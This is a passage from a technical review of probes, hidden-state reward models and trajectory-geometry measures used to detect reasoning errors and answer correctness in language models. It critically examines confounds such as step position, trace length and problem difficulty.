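This detector uses no information about the problem, the text or the model. Its AUROC doesn't depend on the number of steps, as long as all traces have the same length of at least two steps and the first mistake is equally likely at each step. Adding ten traces without mistakes lowers the AUROC to 0.71. With only the original ten traces, leaving out all steps after the first mistake lowers it to 0.68, still well above chance.

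Position is far less useful for identifying the exact step where the first mistake occurs. In this example, always guessing the same step would be right one time in ten. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) calculated the best accuracy that position alone can achieve on this task for ProcessBench, which uses human labels. It was 18% to 23% across the four problem sets, about the same as random guessing. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the steps reached 32% to 52%. A high AUROC over all steps therefore does not show that a method can accurately locate the first mistake.

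A probe can use this shortcut only if hidden states contain information about position, and they do. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided reasoning traces into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to predict which part a token came from. (They call this "progress", but it is the share of the trace already written and has nothing to do with a change in continuation value.)

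On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, the best probe for each of the three models was right between 30% and 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. For Qwen3-4B, the best probe's predictions were off by 1.1 parts on average, which is probably accurate enough to gain much of the advantage in the ten-step example. On longer traces, the same probe was right only 21% of the time. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their probes may be detecting token position and typical trace length instead of how close the model is to solving the problem.

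### Controls for a convincing test

Each of these controls removes a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Put all traces of a problem in either the training set or the test set | The probe recognises the problem |
| Compare only steps at the same position | The measure registers how late a step comes |
| Train a text-only model on the same steps | The wording alone gives the label away |
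| Predict the label from token and step counts | The measure registers length |
| Retrain the probe on shuffled labels | The probe is flexible enough to fit anything |
| Test on a new model | The relation is a quirk of one network |
| Test on a new dataset | The relation depends on one dataset's topics or format |

Comparison with random labels is the oldest of these checks. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and non-linear ones low selectivity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how accuracy can mislead without this check. Non-linear probes for the colour of an object included the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of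 the time in all six models, but there were only about eight colours, and probes trained on control labels did at least as well.

However, ordinary shuffling does not reveal the position shortcut. In the ten-step example, a probe that uses only the step number would have an AUROC of 0.83 on the real labels and about 0.5 on shuffled ones, so it would look highly selective. Comparing only steps with the same number removes the shortcut and lowers this probe's AUROC to exactly 0.5, but it leaves only 165 of the 2,475 pairs.

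Mehrafarin and Konstas controlled for position another way, by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. Each position keeps its original share of recovering states, so a probe can use only position to predict the shuffled labels. For the Llama model, probes trained on these labels had an average AUROC of 0.55, far below the 0.84 for the real labels, so position explains little of that result. Differences between questions could still explain some of it, because the shuffling also breaks the link between a question and its labels. If some questions are easy and most of their states are recovering, a probe trained on the real labels can score higher than this control by detecting easy questions. Comparing steps within the same trace would remove the effect of difficulty but bring back the effect of position.

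Matching steps by number also has a limit, because steps with the same number can play different roles. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) points out that the second step may only set up the problem in one solution but contain the main calculation in another. A measure that only distinguishes setup from calculation could then seem to detect errors, because calculations go wrong more often. Researchers can reduce this problem by also matching steps by role.

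Trace length can reverse a result. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found that models take less direct paths on harder programming problems. But harder problems also lead to longer traces, and longer paths are less direct regardless of difficulty. When the study removed the part of each measure that length could predict, harder problems had more direct paths. The same reversal appeared in mathematics and in logic puzzles. A simpler correction is to divide by the number of tokens, as *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) does for individual sentences.

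Scrambling the order of the steps' vectors is another useful check for geometric measures. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) includes a version of this control. It also compares models only on problems that both solved, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the results. Scrambling changes path length and turning angles but not effective dimension. If a measure still agrees with the labels after scrambling, that agreement doesn't depend on the path the model took.

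The text-only baseline matters because hidden states carry a lot of information about wording. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tested how often two detectors picked the correct option in multiple-choice questions. One was a linear probe on a single middle layer, and the other used only the changes between layers. On the training benchmark, the probe was right 68.6% of the time and the other detector 62.2%. But the probe's hidden states also contained more information about how the answers were worded, and its lead shrank to 0.9 percentage points on new reasoning benchmarks, so much of its advantage was specific to the training benchmark.

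Success on new models and datasets doesn't by itself show that a probe tracks step quality, because the position shortcut can transfer too. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* trained probes to identify the step number in grade-school math solutions and tested them across a base model, an instruction-tuned model and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Accuracy stayed above 90%, even though the models wrote solutions of different lengths. A probe that had learned only that late steps are wrong would probably also work on all three models, and on any new dataset that counts every step after the first mistake as wrong.

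## Reading step quality from hidden states with trained probes

Several studies train probes to predict from hidden states whether a model's reasoning is correct. Most label the reasoning by whether an answer is correct, either the final answer or one that appears partway through the trace. ReProbe, the main exception, trains its probes on step labels and compares them directly with PRMs.

### Intermediate answers in long traces

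A reasoning model's long trace can contain many answers to the same problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict which of these intermediate answers are correct. They split each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and started a new chunk at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted any answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one.

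In the shirt problem, the first chunk might end in $34 and be labeled "wrong". A second might begin "Wait, the tax applies to the reduced price", end in $33, and be labeled "correct". The labels don't cover the steps inside a chunk, so a chunk that reaches $33 through errors that cancel out also counts as correct.

The probe takes the final-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token and outputs the probability that the chunk's answer is right. The team tried linear probes and small neural networks, and a linear probe was often good enough. They trained a separate probe for each combination of six open reasoning models and four datasets. These are the AUROCs for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning:

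| Probe's training data | Tested on GSM8K (grade school) | MATH | AIME (competition) | KnowLogic (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | – | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | – |

The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from mathematics to logic. The AIME figures are imprecise because that test set has only 30 problems.

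Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. When a well-calibrated probe gives answers a 0.80 probability of being right, about 80% of them are. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that are right, computed over groups of answers with similar predictions. On the dataset a probe was trained on, this error was between 0.01 and 0.14. When the dataset changed, the error grew much more than the AUROC fell. For the Llama model's AIME answers, it was 0.10 with the probe trained on AIME and between 0.25 and 0.31 with the three trained on other datasets. A difference in success rates probably explains much of this. About 77% of the model's MATH chunks contain a right answer, compared with 35% of its AIME chunks, so a probe that has learned the usual success rate on MATH will give AIME answers probabilities that are too high.

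To find out how early the signal appears, the team trained a probe on the paragraphs inside each chunk, using the correctness of the next answer as the label. For the Llama model on MATH, accuracy rose quickly over the first tenth of a chunk, changed little until the last tenth, and rose again to a peak of 79%. It was 14 points below the peak at the 10% mark, 10 points below halfway through, and 5 points below at the 95% mark.

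Always guessing "correct" would score about 77% at the end of a chunk, which makes these accuracies less impressive. But accuracy understates the probe's performance, because training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers. The AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that the probe detects a real signal.

### Difficulty and the first few tokens

These AUROCs pool answers from many problems, so a probe could score well just by recognising which problems are easy. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) gives enough detail to estimate how large this effect can be.

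Qwen3-8B generated one solution to each of 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. At several points in each trace, a linear probe used the final-layer states of the last four tokens to predict whether the final answer would be right. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was already 0.84. David concludes that the model assesses its own chance of success almost immediately.

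Four tokens are too few to contain a reasoning step, so the prediction must come almost entirely from the problem. It is closest to an estimate of V_0, the chance of success before the model has written anything. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. About 73% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong answers were therefore on easy problems. A score that records only whether a problem is easy or hard would have

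AUROC = ½ × (1 + 0.73 − 0.18) ≈ 0.77.

The probe beat this by 0.07. Its AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detects something beyond the two levels of difficulty, though some of that could be finer differences in difficulty. After 32 tokens, the figures were 0.84 and 0.76.

The experiment also capped each solution at 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit. Based on the success rates, about 621 answers were wrong, so many of the traces counted as wrong may just have been unfinished. In that case, the probe partly predicts which problems need long solutions.

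David compared the probe with trace length and next-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Together these reached an AUROC of at most 0.59. They are weak baselines, though, because neither contains much information about the problem. A small text model trained to predict success from the problem statement would be a stronger baseline.

### Choosing among traces of one problem

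Best-of-N selection removes the effect of difficulty because all the candidates answer the same problem. Guo, Wu and Yu (2025), in *Reward Inside the Model*, used it to test ELHSR, a linear reward model that scores a trace from its hidden states. For each token, ELHSR joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector. From this vector it calculates a reward *r* and a gate *g*, a weight between 0 and 1. The score for the trace is the weighted average

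R = (g_1 r_1 + … + g_T r_T) / (g_1 + … + g_T).

Suppose a trace has three tokens with rewards of 1, 1 and −3, and gates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Its score is −2.3 / 1.3 ≈ −1.77, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.15 that the answer is right. Training uses eight traces for each of 6,000 problems and adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the correctness of the final answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, ELHSR has about 270,000 parameters, while the text-based reward models in the comparison have about seven billion or more.

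When choosing among 64 traces per MATH problem from this Llama model, ELHSR picked a right answer 62.6% of the time, and the best text-based model did so 53.4% of the time. A single trace was right 47.2% of the time. Averaged over three language models and three values of N, the number of traces per problem, ELHSR scored 57.5% on MATH and the best text-based model scored 52.9%. The gap was smaller on grade-school problems, where ELHSR scored 89.0% and the best text-based model scored 88.2%.

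This is good evidence that hidden states distinguish right from wrong traces of the same problem, but weaker evidence that they do so better than text. ELHSR was trained on the tested models' own solutions to the same kinds of problems, whereas most of the text-based models were not. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one text-based model on such solutions, but its MATH average stayed at about 51%, so the fine-tuning may not have been effective. The main comparison also includes neither a PRM nor a majority vote.

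Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker correctness signal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and suggested that training on long reasoning traces strengthens the signal. In a preliminary test, Guo and colleagues averaged the same model's hidden states over each MATH trace, and a linear classifier then distinguished right traces from wrong ones with about 80% accuracy at every layer. Zhang and colleagues used only the last token's state, which could explain the difference. However, the 80% comes from pooled problems, so some of it may reflect differences in problem difficulty.

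ELHSR is trained on whether the final answer is right, without labels for where a mistake occurs, so its token rewards are not step scores. A low reward at step 3 of the shirt trace could reflect the wrong tax or a phrase that often appears in failed attempts.

### ReProbe and its step labels

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on labels for individual steps. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote three traces for each of 10,800 problems from PRM800K, with one step per line. An LLM then labelled every step. For one version of the probe this was DeepSeek-R1, and for the other it was Qwen3-8B itself.

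Both annotators saw the right answer. They had to judge whether each step was "both logically correct and relevant", and to report errors that would prevent a correct solution. The labels therefore mix a step's logical correctness with its relevance and its effect on the outcome.

The reasoning model's weights stay frozen. As the model writes, the probe collects the hidden states of every layer for each token in a step. A linear layer shrinks these states, a small transformer combines information across tokens, and the probe averages the results over the step. A two-layer classifier then outputs the probability that the step is correct. The probe has fewer than ten million parameters. Another version replaces the hidden states with attention weights (how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it) and the logits of the most likely next tokens.

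A linear probe that scored each token separately did worse, so ReProbe's results are not evidence that a linear formula can measure step quality.

The study measures error detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the detector flags. Unlike an AUROC, this measure has no fixed chance level, because random guessing scores the share of wrong steps in the data. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B's traces on three mathematics datasets and on five covering planning and general questions, with DeepSeek-R1's labels as the reference:

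| Scorer | Training labels | Mathematics | Planning and questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Probability the model gave the step | – | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts | 0.311 | 0.536 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | Humans | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | Rollouts and an LLM judge | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, hidden states | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 |
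| ReProbe, hidden states | Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.667 |

ReProbe nearly matches PRMs more than 750 times larger in mathematics. It scores higher than they do on planning and general questions, although it was trained only on mathematical traces. An earlier version of the paper says the team chose among training checkpoints partly by their results on samples from both general-question datasets, so those two datasets, unlike the planning ones, may not have been entirely new to the probe.

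ReProbe also ran 2.6 to 25 times faster than the PRMs. A PRM can score text from any model, but ReProbe depends on the hidden states of the reasoning model it was trained on, so each new model needs its own probe, which takes about four GPU-hours to train.

### What the shared annotator does to the comparison

DeepSeek-R1 supplied the test labels and, for one version of the probe, the training labels. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample from PRM800K, and on about 90% of 1,000 steps from other datasets that the team labelled by hand. High agreement can still leave many mistakes among the rare "wrong" labels. For example, if 60 of 1,000 steps are wrong, an annotator that catches 90% of them but also rejects 2% of the correct steps will be right 97.5% of the time. Yet about a quarter of the steps it labels "wrong" will be correct.

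A probe trained on such labels can learn the annotator's mistakes and score higher by repeating them. The PRMs learned from other labels, so they don't have this advantage. If this advantage explained ReProbe's results, the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's labels should do best. But the version trained on Qwen3-8B's labels did slightly better in both columns, so copying DeepSeek-R1's particular mistakes probably explains little of ReProbe's performance.

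The self-labelled version still shares some influences with the test, however. Both annotators followed the same instructions and saw the right answer, so both probes learned the definition of a good step that the test uses. The PRMs learned other definitions, so a PRM trained only to judge validity loses points here when it accepts a valid but irrelevant step. ReProbe was also trained on the tested model's traces, in the same one-line format, whereas the PRMs had to judge a model whose traces they weren't trained on.

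The comparison is therefore between two complete systems that differ in more than their source of information. To isolate the effect of that source, researchers could train a text-only model on the same 32,000 labelled traces and test both on human labels. If the text-only model did equally well, the hidden states would offer a more efficient way to get information that the text already contains.

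Results for other models are less favourable to the probe. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the team tested the attention-and-logit version, trained on labels from Qwen3-8B. It scored 0.300 in mathematics, against 0.373 for the PRM trained on human labels. On the other subjects the two were nearly equal, at 0.538 for the probe and 0.535 for the PRM.

The team also tested two Qwen3 models that wrote free-form reasoning, and treated each sentence as a step. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, labeled each sentence given the preceding text, so these labels are closer to local validity. The probe's average score over all eight datasets was 0.447 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, against 0.427 for the best PRM. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 0.585, against 0.613 for the Qwen PRM. The probe was ahead on five of the eight datasets but far behind on grade-school problems (0.535 against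 0.930).

Ni and colleagues found that combining probes with PRMs worked better than using either alone. Adding the attention-and-logit probe to the PRM trained on human labels raised the PRM's score from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.613 to 0.674 on grade-school problems. They argue that probes and PRMs therefore detect different things, but two imperfect detectors often do better together even when both use the same information. The gain could also come from the test's definition of a good step, which the probe includes and the PRM lacks.

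The differences are smaller when the methods are judged by the final answer. Averaged over the eight datasets, a single trace from Qwen3-8B was right 59.8% of the time. Best-of-N selection raised this to 61.5% with the Qwen PRM and to between 61.9% and 62.8% with the four versions of ReProbe. On free-form reasoning from the 1.7-billion-parameter model, ReProbe reached 60.6%, no better than choosing the trace the model gave the highest probability, while the best PRM reached 63.0%.

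Beam search gives the scorer more influence because it keeps only the five best partial traces after each step. The two hidden-state probes reached 73.2% and 76.6% over seven datasets, and the two PRMs reached 70.7% and 71.6%. One of the attention-and-logit probes reached only 70.0%, so the choice of labels and features mattered as much as the choice between a probe and a PRM.

### Identical text from different internal processes

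A PRM gives two identical traces the same score, however the model produced them. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (Han, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "textual reward aliasing" and proposes rewarding internal states instead. Its argument starts from attention, which gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens before it. Different weights can produce the same average. If three tokens supply the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give 2. The paper shows that alternative weights always exist once a trace is long enough relative to the number of dimensions in the vectors.

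This supports less than they conclude. If two sets of weights give the same average, everything the model computes from that average is also the same, so the difference between the weights cannot affect the answer. A fixed model that processes a fixed prompt and trace also computes the same hidden states every time, so identical text can come from different processes only if the prompt or the model differs. The hint experiments by Mirtaheri and Belkin are a real example, since a model can write the same solution with or without a hint in its prompt. Reinforcement learning is another, because it changes the model's weights during training.

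The Attention Process Reward Model (APRM) has about 46 million parameters. It combines final-layer hidden states with attention weights averaged over the last few layers and gives one score to the whole trace. It is trained to score traces that reach the right answer above traces for the same question that reach a wrong one. Despite its name, it is therefore an outcome reward model that uses internal states. A second training objective teaches it to lower a trace's score when the attention weights have been scrambled.

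One experiment, meant to show that APRM uses attention, shuffled the attention weights and kept the hidden states fixed. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of trace pairs that APRM ranked correctly fell from 78.6% to 62.5%. Without the second objective, which trains it to react to damaged weights, APRM ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly before shuffling and 76.2% after. Attention therefore seems to add about two points, and most of the drop comes from the second objective.

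Better evidence comes from another LLM, GLM-5.1, which rated the reasoning quality of 1,200 traces from each of two Qwen3 models. Among traces with right answers, APRM's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.40 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one, so APRM does more than detect right answers. Correlations of about 0.32 and 0.33 remained after the team controlled for the question, the correctness of the answer and the length of the trace. The team did not control for other features of the text, for example by including a PRM's score, so the analysis cannot show that the hidden states reveal anything that the text does not.

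Adding APRM's score to the reinforcement learning reward raised the smaller model's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 33.4% to 34.8%. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 52.6% to 56.0%, but half of that gain comes from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems. The larger model's average accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

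Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to use that information. They applied their probe to the Llama model's MATH traces and cut each one off at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability of being correct was above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the traces were 19% shorter. With 0.85, accuracy was 88.2% and the traces were 24% shorter. With 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens.

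The model often continues after reaching an answer that the probe rates as almost certainly right. But the probe learned to read the hidden states from about 1,000 problems with known answers, and the model has no such probe. Its training also didn't teach it to stop early, since it learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's long traces. The saving from early stopping doesn't prove that the probe can tell a right answer from a wrong one within the same trace. A probe that only recognised easy problems would also beat a fixed stopping point, because it would stop early on those and let the hard ones continue.

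Decoding information from a hidden state does not, on its own, show whether the model uses it. Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the model uses only *x* to choose its next token. If *y* usually rises and falls with *x*, a probe could rely entirely on *y* and still predict the model's success accurately. Raising *y* would raise the probe's score but not change the model's behaviour.

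Steering tests this directly by changing the hidden states while the model writes. In *GeoSteer*, Kazama, Shirafuji and Saito (2026) tried to steer models toward better reasoning on grade-school problems. A teacher model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote both sound and deliberately flawed solutions, then scored each prefix from 0 to 1 according to whether it contained enough information to reach the right answer. The scores are one LLM's estimates of something close to continuation value, made without rollouts.

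The team ran these solutions through the model to be steered and collected its hidden states. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduced each state to a shorter vector. A second network learned to predict the teacher's score from that vector. During reasoning, the system finds the direction in which a small change to the hidden state *h* would raise the predicted score *R* fastest, and moves the state a distance β that way:

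h′ = h + β × ∇R / ‖∇R‖.

The table gives the percentage of right final answers for four Qwen3 models:

| Steering strength β | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.0 | 82.3 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 82.9 | 90.5 | 90.6 |
| 150 | 50.9 | 84.9 | 89.8 | 91.3 |
| 300 | 28.7 | 84.7 | 88.9 | 91.3 |

Only the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved clearly, by up to 2.6 points. The 4-billion-parameter model never beat its unsteered accuracy at any of the eight steering strengths tested, and the smallest model lost more than half of its right answers at the strongest setting. The abstract reports an average gain of 0.9 points, which appears to be calculated from each model's best strength. With the same strength for all four models, the average gain is at most 0.1 points.

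Kazama and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the reasoning with and without steering. For the largest model at a steering strength of 150, GPT-4o preferred the steered trace in 8.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 1.5%, with no winner in the rest. For the smallest model at 300, it preferred the unsteered trace in 59.9% of cases and the steered one in 15.6%. Steering changed the text, and GPT-4o sometimes judged the result better, but nobody labelled the steps to see whether fewer were wrong.

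If pushing a hidden state in some direction fails to raise accuracy, the model may still use the information. A large push can move the state outside the range that later layers can process, which would harm any model's output. This may have happened to the smallest model. A gain in accuracy should be compared with the effect of equally large pushes in random directions, since those could change accuracy too. A gain can also depend on information that the model lacks, as in the experiment by Mehrafarin and Konstas, where building the successful directions required the right answers.

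## The shape of the reasoning path and the correctness of the final answer

In most studies of trajectory shape, researchers sample traces, label each one right or wrong by its final answer, and test whether the paths of the two groups differ. A measure can differ between the groups without containing any information about individual steps. Path length, for example, is a single number for the whole trace, so it cannot show that step 3 of the shirt trace is worse than step 2. It can still predict whether the answer is correct if hard problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

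Scoring a step detector against the final answer can also make a good detector look weak. Suppose a detector is given only the first two steps of each trace and correctly classifies every one as right or wrong. If a quarter of the wrong-answer traces contain a mistake that early, and none of the right-answer traces do, the detector ranks that quarter correctly and the rest at chance. Its AUROC against the final answer is only 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63.

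### A region for each step number

*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* probed three versions of Llama 3.1 8B for step numbers. The prompt told the models to begin each step with a numbered "Step" marker and to put another marker before the final answer. Each probe had to distinguish the states just before one marker from those just before all the others.

The probes for step 1 were more than 99% accurate at every layer of all three models. Step 1 is easy to identify because the token before the first marker is normally the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem. Later steps are a better test. For step 5, accuracy was between 58% and 77% at the lowest layer and passed 90% only after layer 6.

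The base model already had these regions, so instruction tuning and reasoning training did not create them. Training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mainly made the end of a solution recognisable at earlier layers. At the lowest layer, a probe identified the states before the answer marker with over 99% accuracy in the model trained this way, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one.

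The regions do not depend entirely on the printed markers. When the prompt left the format open, the instruction-tuned model still wrote numbered "Step" markers in 64.5% of its solutions to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset. On the solutions without markers, the existing probes were at least 84% accurate at their best layers, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 59%. The regions therefore seem to reflect how far a solution has progressed. Right and wrong solutions pass through the same regions, so a step's region does not reveal whether the step is valid.

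### Differences that appear late

To look for a correctness signal, the study measured the distance between final-layer states at successive markers. These are the averages for the instruction-tuned model on GSM8K:

| Move | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 marker to step 2 marker | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step marker to last step marker | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step marker to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

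The first move is equally long in solutions with right and wrong answers. Near the end, moves are shorter in solutions with wrong answers, and the last move is 12% shorter.

The study then trained linear classifiers to predict whether the final answer was right. Classifiers given the last move and the state before the answer marker had an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers, with a peak of 0.87 at layer 29. The average was 0.63 for classifiers given the move from the first marker to the second.

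The path a model takes to its final state seems to add little or nothing to what the final state already shows about whether the answer is correct. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, the best classifier with late-trajectory features had an AUROC of 0.853, averaged over three random seeds, and the best classifier with only the last state had 0.859. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that correctness shows in how the model reaches its final state as well as in where it ends up.

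The paper also describes the prediction as "mid-reasoning", but the last state comes after the model has written all its steps. In the shirt trace, the text would already contain "the total is $34" by then.

The late divergence is weak evidence about intermediate steps. An early AUROC of 0.63 could come from a perfect error detector if a quarter of the wrong-answer traces had gone wrong by then, or from a weak measure of problem difficulty. The late AUROC is just as ambiguous. The model's state may change when it makes a mistake and stay changed, or the model may only become less certain when it is about to answer. Final answers can't distinguish these explanations, because a trace that fails at step 2 gets the same label as one that fails at step 6.

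Trace length explains little of the late result. The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.65, and the trajectory features still reached 0.85 after the researchers balanced the data for length. But the signal does depend on the task and the format. The classifier trained on GSM8K fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH problems and to 0.64 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. It fell to 0.60 on free-format GSM8K solutions, although the problems were of the same kind. The step-number probes transferred much better, so success in detecting position does not show whether a correctness signal will transfer.

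The researchers also used the classifier to decide when the model should keep reasoning. It flagged 12.3% of the test solutions, about 160, of which 90 were wrong. Making the model write another step in these cases corrected 26 wrong answers but made 14 right ones wrong, a net gain of 0.9 percentage points. Adding a step to every solution lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

Another experiment changed the hidden states directly. The researchers averaged the states of correct solutions at each step number to get an ideal path. Whenever a new solution strayed too far from this path, they pushed its state back toward it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. There was no comparison with equally large pushes in random directions, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the ideal path.

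### Distance and direction in long traces

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, often without numbered steps. In *Tracing the Traces*, Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025) cut reasoning traces into 500-token segments and averaged the hidden states in each. They then calculated three signals at every layer, without any training, and averaged each signal across the layers. They tested three models of about 14 billion parameters each, with five traces per problem, on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and route-planning puzzles. They labelled each trace only by whether its final answer was right.

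| Signal | Calculation for N segments | Right answers have | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | Distance from first to last segment, divided by N | Higher values | 0.71 | 0.63–0.92 |
| Cumulative change | Sum of the distances between neighbouring segments | Lower values | 0.74 | 0.66–0.95 |
| Aligned change | Mean cosine between each move and the overall displacement | Higher values | 0.73 | 0.64–0.91 |

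The highest value for each signal came from Qwen3-14B on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Measures of the model's confidence in its answer did much worse, with mean AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.59.

Vilas and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning moves further and more directly toward its final state, while unsuccessful reasoning wanders. But trace length could produce all three results. If every move has a length of 1, aligned change equals directness, which is about 1/√*m* for *m* random moves, and the displacement is about √*m*:

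| Signal | 5,000 tokens (10 segments) | 20,000 tokens (40 segments) |
|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Cumulative change | 9 | 39 |
| Aligned change | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Both paths are random, yet the short one scores better on all three signals. Dividing net change by N is meant to control for length, but it overcorrects here because net change grows more slowly than N. If wrong answers tend to come from longer traces, the signals will have the same signs as in the study even if the paths don't otherwise differ.

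The study gives no AUROC for length alone. It argues that length is unreliable because choosing the shortest of five answers is 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote. But that test compares traces for the same problem, while the AUROCs pool problems of different difficulty. Length could therefore predict correctness poorly within a problem and still explain much of the pooled result.

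Two further experiments are more convincing. In the first, Vilas and colleagues calculated net and cumulative change after a fixed number of tokens, which largely removes the effect of length. The AUROC passed 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens, so some signal remained, although problem difficulty could still account for it. In the second, they started five traces for each problem and, after 2,000 tokens, used a small classifier on the signals to choose which one to finish. This was 2.1 points more accurate on average than a majority vote over five complete traces, and used 61% fewer tokens. Difficulty cannot explain the classifier's choices, because it compared traces of the same problem. The accuracy gains are small, though, and amount to one or two problems on AIME.

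### Displacement and curvature

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalars*, present TRACED as a method for assessing reasoning quality, but they have no step labels. They sampled ten traces per question, and a program compared each final answer with the known one. Where the program found a mismatch or an unclear answer, Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the trace, instructed to consider both its reasoning and its answer. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on over 95% of 100 checked traces. The appendix also gives a stricter rule, under which both the program and the judge must accept a trace, so the exact procedure is unclear. Either way, each trace gets a single label that depends mainly on its answer, and a trace with a wrong answer counts as a "hallucination".

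TRACED works on the final-layer state of every token. It first rescales the states so that distances reflect changes in the logits for the next token. It then keeps eight directions, chosen with the correctness labels, along which correct traces move a lot relative to wrong ones. For a trace of T tokens at the resulting points z, displacement is

M = ‖z_T − z_0‖ / T.

For two successive moves *v* and *w* with an angle θ between them, the paper's curvature formula simplifies to

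κ = ‖*w*‖ sin θ / ‖*v*‖²,

and the trace's curvature K is the average of κ. In all four models tested, traces with right answers tended to have higher displacement and lower curvature. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as more progress and more stability.

Both measures, however, depend on the length of the moves. If every move is half as long and the angles stay the same, M halves and K doubles. The curvature K therefore changes with scale, although the paper calls it scale-invariant. A trace with small moves can look both stalled and unstable even if it turns no more sharply than other traces. The angle θ alone would be a fairer measure of turning.

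A classifier that combines M and K averaged an AUROC of 0.74 over the four models and six datasets, compared with 0.71 for a linear probe on the last token's state. It beat the probe in 22 of the 24 model-dataset combinations, but in several by less than 0.01. For a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, displacement alone averaged 0.74, curvature alone 0.71, and both together 0.79.

The method selects directions in which correct traces move a lot, so their higher displacement in those directions is partly a result of the selection. Testing on separate questions keeps this from inflating the AUROCs, but the broader claim that correct reasoning covers more distance is still affected. In the one comparison that used the full space instead of the eight directions, the area under the precision–recall curve for the Llama model fell only from 0.83 to 0.81 on GSM8K and from 0.66 to 0.62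 on GPQA, so the measures kept most of their predictive power.

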